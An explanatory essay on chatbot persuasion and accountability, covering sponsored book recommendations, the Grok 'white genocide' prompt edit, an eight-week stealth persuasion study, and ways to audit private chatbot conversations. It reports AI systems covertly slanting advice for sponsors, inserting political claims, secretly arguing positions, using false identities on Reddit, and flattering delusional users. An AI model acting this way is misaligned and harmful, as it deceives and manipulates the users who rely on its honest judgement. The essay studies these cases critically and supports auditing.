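A human bookseller on commission is a good test of whether the wrong lies in the private conversation or in the hidden conflict of interest. Suppose a customer asks for a novel for her father, who is recovering from an operation and loves the sea. A publisher secretly pays the bookseller $2 for every copy she sells of a certain thriller. She recommends it warmly and says that a sea story, which would have suited him better, is rather slow. The bookseller has wronged the customer, although no machine is involved.

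A columnist secretly paid by the bus company wrongs his readers in the same way, although he has spoken to none of them. But if the bookseller works at a stall under the publisher's name and says she sells only its books, the customer can't complain of a hidden interest, even if the conversation is just as private and persuasive. In these cases, the wrong depends on the hidden conflict of interest, not on the one-to-one form.

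Whether a commission is a problem depends on whether the customer could reasonably have expected the bias it creates and allowed for it. A bookseller who earns the same percentage on every book has a reason to sell the customer something, which most customers expect, but no special reason to push one title over another at the same price. Bias might be a little more excusable in an assistant on a shop's own website than in a general-purpose chatbot, because shoppers know that the shop wants a sale.

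A one-to-one conversation can still make the wrong worse, as with the chatbot that left out the interest on deferred tax. The bookseller knows about the father and the sea, so she knows she is giving this customer poor advice.

### Most people who kept their book did not change their minds

A defender of the persuasive chatbot could say it did no harm. Of the 404 people in the persuasion group, about 152 chose their book over the dollar, and 126 of them still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored. People in this group were also about as confident that their book suited them as those who used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created genuine conviction.

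This is a reasonable reply, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Most of the group had taken the dollar before anyone told them about the sponsorship. The books cost $7.40 on average, so these people apparently didn't care much about their choice. Those who had kept their book could exchange it only for cash, so keeping it shows that they valued it at more than a dollar, but not that they preferred it to the books the chatbot had played down. The 126 also include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had nothing to reconsider. Even so, about one in six of those who had kept their book gave it up, compared with about one in thirteen in the search group.

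Choosing the sponsored books at random also limited the possible harm, whereas a real sponsor may pay to promote something that people have good reason to avoid. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The harm in that case is easy to see, but the bookseller's customer would have a complaint even if her father enjoyed the thriller, because she had asked for the bookseller's honest judgement and didn't get it.

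### Why labels did so little

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference could be chance. The plausible effect ranges from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about four, so labels may have helped somewhat. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book, about twice the share in the chat-placement group.

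Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't take it into account when they judged what the chatbot said. Only 39.9 per cent reported any bias, although the researchers had warned them all. Some may not have thought that openly declared promotion counted as bias. But people evidently learned something new when the researchers later explained the experiment in full, because the share keeping their book fell by 5 points, about as much as in the groups that had seen no label.

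The label also failed to reveal much of the slant, because it marked the sponsored book, while the faint praise and caveats were in the descriptions of the other four. A shopper who ignored the chatbot's enthusiasm for the sponsored book could still conclude that the others were dull. The models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

People may have understood the label and not minded, since they were getting a free book that looked good. In that case, the label let them choose knowingly. But someone who thinks "Sponsored" means only that a publisher paid for a good position can't choose knowingly when the model is also disparaging competing books.

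Disclosure is therefore necessary, but it is a poor remedy by itself. Warnings about political persuasion have a similar weakness. A company could turn its adviser into an advertiser, add a label to satisfy a disclosure rule, and keep most of the persuasive effect. Salvi and colleagues propose stronger measures, such as separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors examine the model's instructions, and limiting the persuasive techniques it may use.

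Users can also partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably helps because it gives every option the same columns and leaves less room for faint praise, but it protects only people who think to ask for one.

### How chatbot companies handle advertising

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on the free and cheapest paid plans. The month before, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI labels advertisements, keeps them visually separate from answers, does not show them near topics such as health and politics, and does not let advertisers see people's chats.

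The business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August and said that this revenue helps pay for free access. By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and the service was available in 89 countries. Adegbola (2026), in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*, reports that Google plans to use conversations to detect when someone may want to buy something.

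OpenAI also chooses advertisements based on the topic of the current conversation and, unless the user turns this off, past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what a person wants over several turns and runs the auction for the advertising space. The advertisements are personalised, but if OpenAI keeps its promise, they don't change ChatGPT's answers.

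That promise separates ChatGPT's advice from its advertising, so its ordinary advertisements are more like the chat-placement version than the persuasion version. If OpenAI keeps the promise, the book experiment gives little reason to think that these advertisements are more troubling than those on a search page. But a user can't tell from her own chats whether OpenAI is keeping it. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This is weak reassurance, because a covert bias might not affect such metrics. In the book experiment, people rated their experience with the persuasive chatbot as highly as others rated the neutral one.

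In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advertisement talk to a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* ("ChatGPT ads go beyond banners to conversation") that OpenAI clearly marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

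A Sponsored Agent resembles the bookseller at the publisher's stall. It is openly partial and the user has chosen to talk to it, so the one-to-one form alone is no reason to condemn it. The label may not make the user much harder to persuade, but she can still go back to ChatGPT and ask about competing products. People in the labelled version couldn't do this because their only adviser was also the advertiser. Being able to go back protects her only if ChatGPT's answer is independent and she remembers which of the two she is talking to.

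## One developer's leanings repeated in many private conversations

OpenAI's promise about advertising concerns outsiders who pay to influence people. A company that runs a chatbot can also favour one side without a sponsor, and can do so in every conversation at once. This happened publicly in May 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X.

### How people noticed what Grok was doing

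On 14 May, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a genocide. The claim largely lacks evidence and the South African government strongly denies it, but Musk had often promoted similar views.

Newsday (2025) describes Grok bringing up the claim of white genocide in reply to questions about baseball, video games and HBO. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's reply began by calling the claim highly controversial, then mentioned attacks on farms.

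Anyone could read these replies on X. VentureBeat reports that the journalist Aric Toler read through the page that collected them and that he and others shared screenshots. Golbeck concluded that someone had given Grok a set response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these kept making nearly the same points. She thought whoever did it had mistakenly made the response appear far more often than intended. If it had appeared only in private chats about South Africa, each user would have seen one slanted answer and had no reason to suspect a pattern.

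The replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It didn't name the employee, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In February xAI had also blamed an employee, that time for telling Grok to censor criticism of Musk and President Trump.

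Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, report that Grok blamed its creators for its behavior. After xAI's announcement, it blamed a "rogue employee" instead. A chatbot can repeat whichever explanation is available, so its account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

Nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's mind, and such a clumsy interruption probably persuaded few people. The incident matters more because it shows that one edit can reach a huge number of conversations before anyone outside the company knows about it.

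### Why identical leanings don't cancel out

Suppose 10,000 teachers each discuss the bus tax with one parent. Each teacher leans slightly for or against the tax, which raises or lowers that parent's chance of voting for it by 2 percentage points. The two directions are equally likely, and each teacher's leaning is independent of the others'. The standard deviation of their leanings, *s*, is therefore 2 points.

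Most of these leanings cancel out, but not all, just as 10,000 coin tosses rarely produce exactly 5,000 heads. When leanings are independent, their squared spreads add up, so the total has a squared spread of 10,000 × *s*² and a spread of 100*s*. Dividing by 10,000 teachers gives the spread of their average leaning, *s*/100, which in this example is 0.02 points, or about two votes among the 10,000 parents.

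Suppose all the parents instead talk to one chatbot, which also leans 2 points for or against the tax. A single coin toss now decides the leaning in every conversation, so the average leaning has a spread of *s* instead of *s*/100. The vote moves by 200, even though the chatbot pushes no parent harder than a teacher would have.

Real teachers are less independent than assumed here, since many attended the same colleges and read the same newspapers. If the correlation between any two leanings is *r*, the average of *n* leanings has a spread of *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). A correlation of 0.01 raises the teachers' spread from *s*/100 to about *s*/10, or 20 votes. The chatbot's leaning may also vary from user to user, which lowers its spread. If the parents were split equally between four chatbots with independent leanings, the spread would be *s*/2, or 100 votes. However, companies that train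 their models on much the same text may produce models that lean the same way. The hundredfold difference is therefore an upper limit, but the chatbot should still have a much larger combined effect than the teachers.

The chatbot's total effect resembles the newspaper column's, but the chatbot's leaning may be visible only as a pattern across conversations. The woman worried about her mother could reread her chat carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

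This means it isn't enough to judge each conversation separately. A friend who leans slightly towards the tax has done little or nothing wrong, but a company that knowingly gives ten thousand people the same slight push is acting more like a newspaper owner and should accept the kind of scrutiny newspapers get. However, a shared leaning isn't bad in itself. On questions Hand would call settled, a model that gives everyone the right answer is better than thousands of advisers whose mistakes happen to cancel out. The objection applies to questions like the bus tax, on which reasonable people disagree.

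### Eight weeks of quiet arguments about basic income

Grok's interruptions were easy to spot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a much subtler instruction in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their preferences from their usual chatbot. For four weeks they used the new one for tasks such as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly.

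The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. If a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. The researchers assigned one of these groups, of 632 people, to have a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as part of the final survey. About four-fifths of that group took the survey.

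| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The stealth effect on opinion is only just distinguishable from zero. The effect on the hypothetical vote could be zero, since its plausible range runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

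### Why repeated mentions did not add up

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 per cent of that group never saw it do so. That share would have been higher, but when only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks, the researchers added an economics news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it relates to everyday worries about money and work. Users discuss elections even less often.

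But scarcity explains only part of the result. Among people who received a stealth argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. The researchers also used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

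A brief mention may contain too little to persuade. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. This fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade largely by supplying many claims. The effect of each mention may also have worn off before the next one. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had done so in the past week. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so the difference is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

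Velez and colleagues found that repeating an argument to the same person did little. The example of the teachers concerns repeating an argument across a population, where the votes add up even if nobody hears it twice. The experiment could not show such a total because the chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, whereas a developer with a cause would push everyone the same way.

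The experiment is also weaker evidence about people who raise a subject themselves, as the woman did with the bus tax. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the same researchers ran a smaller test closer to her case. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, roughly five times the main stealth effect, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A company that wanted to influence people quietly might therefore have more effect by slanting its answers to questions they already ask than by raising the subject itself.

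### Could users notice, and could it matter?

People in the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this gives companies a commercial reason for restraint, since stronger persuasion would be easier to notice and users who notice an attempt to manipulate them may leave.

This is a fair point about heavy-handed persuasion, but the stealth group's ratings differed from the control group's by little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The stealth group's trust in the chatbot and use of it did not fall detectably. The researchers could find the difference because they had a control group, whereas ordinary users have no unslanted copy of the chatbot to compare with theirs.

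Velez and colleagues list limits that could have raised or lowered the effects they measured. Most people have not thought much about basic income, so their views on it should be easier to change than their views on abortion or a presidential candidate. The researchers also paid people to use the chatbot, which gave it more opportunities to influence them. But they kept the instruction deliberately mild and did not train the model to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information. The researchers dropped a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

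They still say that effects of this size could matter in a close election. If the one-point estimate were right, a chatbot would shift 10,000 votes for every million voters it talked to. One employee could change the chatbot's instructions, whereas canvassing a million people in person would take a huge operation. But the true effect on votes could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a high-profile or polarised contest.

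### Power over which arguments circulate

A developer can have power over public debate even if its model isn't very persuasive in any one conversation. McKenna argues in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that the main danger of persuasive AI is that a few powerful actors could dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". No one person can think of every argument about a tax, so people depend on others to supply arguments from different sides. Writing and spreading those arguments used to take a lot of work. A model can produce them in minutes, but only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Even if those companies mean well, their choices could decide which side's arguments people hear most.

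Suppose a chatbot writes a forceful letter to the council for anyone who supports a bus tax, but a cautious one full of concessions for anyone who opposes it. The supporters' letters would make the better case, even though the chatbot had not changed anyone's mind. Experiments that measure opinions before and after a conversation would not detect this difference.

Newspaper owners have always had this power too, but they use it in public, where rival papers can answer. Those rivals have weakened, however. INET, an economics research institute, reports that employment in the US newspaper industry fell by 70 per cent between 2006 and 2021, and argues that a handful of technology companies now control much of what people see and read.

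A better reply is that chatbots can also make more arguments available. Most will write a case for or against a tax on request, even for a group that can't afford a speechwriter. The barrier to entry may also be lower than McKenna suggests, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a model that runs on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading model from 2024. This weakens the claim that a few companies could keep an argument out of circulation. It has less effect on their control over what most users get by default, because few people will install another model just to check an answer about buses.

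The developer's power therefore lies mainly in what a model offers unprompted and what it refuses to write. Some refusals are right, such as declining to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory. But the developer still decides where to draw the line, and that decision affects millions of people who had no say in it. Hackenburg and colleagues end their study of expert persuaders by asking "on whose behalf" AI's persuasive ability will be used (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*).

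### Little visible effect on elections so far

Some writers think these worries go well beyond the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7 per cent of them. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained much of an audience.

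Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, explains such failures by saying that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform campaigning. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional.

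There is at least one striking exception. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model's accounts appear to have outperformed about 98 per cent of the forum's users at changing minds, sometimes while using false identities, including that of a rape victim. But the forum's members had asked for arguments, so the model didn't have to win their attention first.

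The sceptics have a strong case against the idea that any campaign with a chatbot can now win an election, but a weaker one against the worry about developers. A campaign has to persuade strangers to answer a text message, while a developer already has its users' attention and pays nothing extra to reach them. However, it lacks a constant supply of political conversations, as the basic-income experiment found.

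Election results are also a crude way to look for a small shared leaning. If polls can miss by four points for other reasons, nobody could detect a one-point shift in either direction caused by chatbots. So the lack of a visible swing is good evidence against very large effects but almost no evidence about small ones. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise leaves open whether foreign campaigns that use AI influence public opinion.

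### What developers say about their own influence

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as the "constitution" Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Lawfare, the constitution sets out broad values meant to guide the model in any situation, and these take precedence over other instructions from Anthropic or a user. If this works as intended, it offers some protection against another employee using the prompt to push a political message, at least where the message conflicts with those values. It also brings one company's values into every conversation, so a mistake in them would affect all of those conversations.

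OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised this document around five values. Two of them bear directly on influence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

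An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more specific about slanted answers. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, it prohibited the model from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting important perspectives. On taxation, for example, the model was to give the arguments for both sides without endorsing either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

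A rule against selective emphasis would forbid an operator's instruction to hide the interest on deferred property tax, but it would be harder to apply to a slight leaning repeated across many conversations. A chatbot could give both sides of the bus tax every time and still put the same side first, or describe it a little more vividly. No single answer would clearly break the rule, so to apply it properly, the company would have to compare many answers and decide what a balanced set looks like on a question that divides the public.

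A developer's stated values also don't guarantee that its model will follow them. Grok's instruction violated xAI's stated values, and the company's main remedy was to publish the system prompts. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI may also influence Grok in ways that a prompt would not reveal, such as additional training. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about these methods too.

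## Auditing conversations that nobody else sees

Critics caught Grok because it was answering in public, where they could read and respond to it as they would to a newspaper. A slanted reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may not notice the slant. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay for journalists, asks who could audit the news once AI gives every reader a different story, and warns that fact-checking would not reveal what a story leaves out.

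When a canvasser talks to a voter or a priest hears a confession, usually nobody can establish later what either of them said. A chatbot conversation leaves a written transcript, normally on the company's servers, so the chat about the bus tax is easier to check than a talk with a neighbour, provided the company allows it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, notes that AI companies could in theory learn from such data how people use their models, but that privacy and practical problems make this difficult.

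### Why Princeton's researchers asked everything four times

Researchers can avoid depending on the company by asking its users for help. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how a team at Princeton University did this in the last days before the US midterm elections of 3 November. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent political questions through the participant's own account and recorded the answers. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most.

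ChatGPT's memory draws on a user's past conversations, including details she never asked it to remember. To test how memory affects political answers, the extension submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers were produced with memory on.

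ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user or the settings changes, so the researchers needed more than one answer with memory on and more than one with it off. Suppose one person's two answers with memory off score 0 and −1, and the two with memory on score −2 and −3. With only one answer of each kind, the researchers might have found a gap of anywhere from one to three points by chance. With all four, they can pair each memory-on answer with each memory-off answer, which gives gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2. Two answers under the same setting differ by 1 point, which is how much ChatGPT varies by itself. Subtracting this from the average gap leaves 1 point attributable to memory.

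In the real data, the subtraction left a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. This figure measures how far apart the answers were, regardless of political direction. When the researchers accounted for direction, they found that memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. They had asked participants about their politics but had not told ChatGPT, so it presumably picked up clues from earlier conversations.

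ChatGPT openly backed a candidate in only two of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory was on in both cases, but that could easily be chance. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and memory made the most difference in answers to questions about news.

An average shift of a tenth of a point is small, equivalent to moving one answer in ten by a full point and leaving the rest unchanged. Moving towards someone's party can also make an answer more balanced. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. The answer became less balanced for a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. It was rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on it was rated −3 and recommended voting for the Democrat.

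This slant differs from a leaning that a model shows to everybody. If memory nudges Democrats one way and Republicans the other, much of its effect on the vote should cancel out, but each side may hear slightly less of the other's case from a source that many people take to be neutral. The audit was not designed to find a shared leaning, because a leaning that is present with memory on and off disappears in the subtraction. To find it, the researchers would have to trust the AI judges' idea of a neutral answer. Their comparison needs less trust, since a judge that leaned left would misjudge all four answers in much the same way.

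The researchers call their results preliminary and say the numbers may change. The evidence that answers moved towards the user's party is weaker than the evidence that memory changed them at all. With memory off, ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and rough location, so the audit may miss some personalisation. Participants asked questions that political scientists had chosen and didn't argue with the replies, and nobody measured whether the answers changed their minds.

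### Test questions, voting aids and company logs

The table compares this approach with three others.

| Method | Who controls it | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent through users' own accounts | Outside researchers, with volunteers | The effect of a real person's history with the chatbot | People who don't volunteer, and what users ask unprompted |
| Questions sent through the developer's programming interface | Outside researchers | Differences between models and changes over time | Memory and other features of the consumer product |
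| Comparison with established voting aids | A regulator | Advice that doesn't fit a voter's stated positions | How many people ask for advice, and slant in other answers |
| Analysis of conversation logs | The company | What people ask, and how often | Whatever the company doesn't look for or doesn't publish |

A programming interface lets software send a model thousands of questions without anyone opening the app. The Princeton team cites the LLM Election Observatory, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as an audit that doesn't reproduce how people use chatbots. According to Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, the Observatory every few days asked several AI systems the same set of questions about the midterms and tracked how the answers varied with the user's location, party and identity. Such regular testing has a good chance of catching a sudden change like Grok's. Researchers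 can also publish all the answers, because they contain no real user's secrets. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) came with a public dataset.

A model may behave differently through its programming interface than in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in both settings. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another AI played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the interface as in the app. In the app, it suggested outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and ran the other way, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. The same interface model's behaviour also completely reversed between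 tests two months apart.

These conversations were about delusions, so they don't show how inaccurate election tests are. But *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) finds a similar problem with benchmark scores. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used a method closer to ordinary use. Its automated browsers visited the public websites, typed at human speed and appeared to be in chosen places, including US counties that had voted differently in 2020. This method accounts for a person's location but not their months of earlier conversations.

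In October 2025 the Dutch data-protection authority tested four chatbots against a different standard: Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that help Dutch voters find a party. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share of first places at 30 per cent and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25. The University of Amsterdam (2025) notes that some other parties almost never came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

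The voting aids gave the regulator something close to a right answer, which Princeton's judges lacked for a question about tariffs. The aids' designers also had to decide which issues to include, but that can hardly explain why some parties vanished. The Jakarta Post (2025) quotes the authority's deputy head, Monique Verdier, warning voters off chatbots because the way they work is "unclear and difficult to verify". The warning came about a week before the vote, in time for people to act on it, but the authority could not say how many voters had asked a chatbot.

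### How often people ask about elections

Companies can count political requests in their logs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations on the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for, which would be about 25 conversations in a sample of that size. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up 0.002 per cent.

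As the vote approached, the share of US conversations that touched on politics rose sharply, to about 10 per cent on Election Day, and the share about elections or voting rose to more than 5 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters on such questions, which would include a referendum on a bus tax, often have no party label to guide them and little news coverage, so a chatbot's advice may influence them more there than in a Senate race.

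Other figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's published data for April and May, uses a narrower category and finds that only about half a per cent of US conversations were about politics. Of those, 3 per cent ended in advice or a recommendation. Politics' share of conversations rose by about 20 per cent in states holding primaries in May. Surveys count people instead of conversations, and their figures are much larger. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates that between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. In Britain, 13 per cent of eligible voters did so in the week before the 2024 election, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The survey figures are compatible with politics' small share of conversations, because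 a person may ask about an election only once a year and still follow the answer.

Anthropic's count covers what people asked Claude, not which way its answers leaned. Outsiders also have to trust such reports, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. But even an accurate count of one-sided replies would be hard to interpret. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined public collections of chats and found that 89.5 per cent of people's political messages were for seeking information, writing or working on documents. If most of the people who want help with a letter about the bus tax support it, most of the letters in the logs will argue for the tax, even if the chatbot would have helped opponents just as well. Auditors need test questions to distinguish a biased chatbot from one-sided requests, and logs to know which questions are worth testing.

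### Letting outsiders study the logs

Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could catch covert persuasion, since it has to show up in what the chatbot writes. Anyone can send a chatbot test questions, but outsiders can study logs of real conversations only with the company's help. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot the company ran in spring 2026 with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations.

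The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation in the sample. Anthropic's software grouped similar answers, Claude described each group, and the researchers received the descriptions and the number of conversations in each. An auditor could use the same system to ask whether each reply about property tax favoured one side. Stanford studied how people work with Claude, Oxford studied how they feel while using it, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers, but none of them studied political slant.

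The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, ran every query on its own servers, and had the final say over which results to hand over. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed or edited results covering between 3 and 4.3 per cent of the conversations in each study because they described ways around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading answers. These decisions may all have been sensible, but an audit for political bias would be more convincing if someone else made them.

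The pilot also left out business accounts and companies that build their own products on Claude. If the bus company ran a chatbot on Claude to promote the tax, its conversations would not have been in the sample, although the company has a clearer motive to slant them than Anthropic does.

Analysis by AI introduces its own errors. Anthropic warns that Claude will find something to criticise in every conversation if the question demands a criticism. Similarly, an auditor who asks which side a reply favours, without allowing "neither" as an answer, may find bias everywhere. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading results on Claude's logs, because people use Claude for different things. The privacy rules forbade reading the conversations in those logs, so nobody could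 spot such mistakes that way.

Those rules exist because people tell chatbots private things, as the woman did about her mother's house and pension. Deleting their names would not fully protect them, because a neighbour might recognise the family from the remaining details. A newspaper column doesn't raise this problem, because it was published for everyone to read.

One reply is to release only statistics about large groups. Anthropic's system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. To test the results, the company gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone, as an intruder with any public information and the best available AI might. They could not identify any user, but they traced one group to a popular open-source program from distinctive wording in the group's description. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group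 size substantially.

Larger minimums protect people better, but they also hide anything that happens to only a few. If a chatbot discouraged voters in one small county, the affected conversations might fall below the threshold and be left out of the results. Privacy review also takes time. The pilot began in February and the appendix appeared in August, and an election campaign could have started and ended in between.

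Princeton's researchers relied on consent to protect privacy instead. Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software removed other sensitive details. This respects participants' wishes and lets researchers study small differences between individual answers. But it covers only volunteers, and people who confide a great deal in a chatbot may be among the least likely to volunteer.

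Regulators may be able to demand access that researchers have to request. *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* ("AI, tell me who to vote for") (Badouard, 2026) reports that French and European regulators are bringing in data specialists to develop new methods of auditing chatbots. Badouard wonders how many people will wake up on 18 April 2027, the day of the first round of France's presidential election, and ask a chatbot whom to vote for in light of their past months of conversation. An audit that tests chatbots without memory of earlier conversations would miss this use.

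### How much public scrutiny can an audit restore?

In one respect, auditors can examine a chatbot more thoroughly than critics can examine a newspaper. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, change one detail about the user, and compare the answers. Critics can't have a columnist rewrite a column for a reader with a different political history. Audits are therefore well suited to finding a leaning that a developer's chatbot shows across many conversations.

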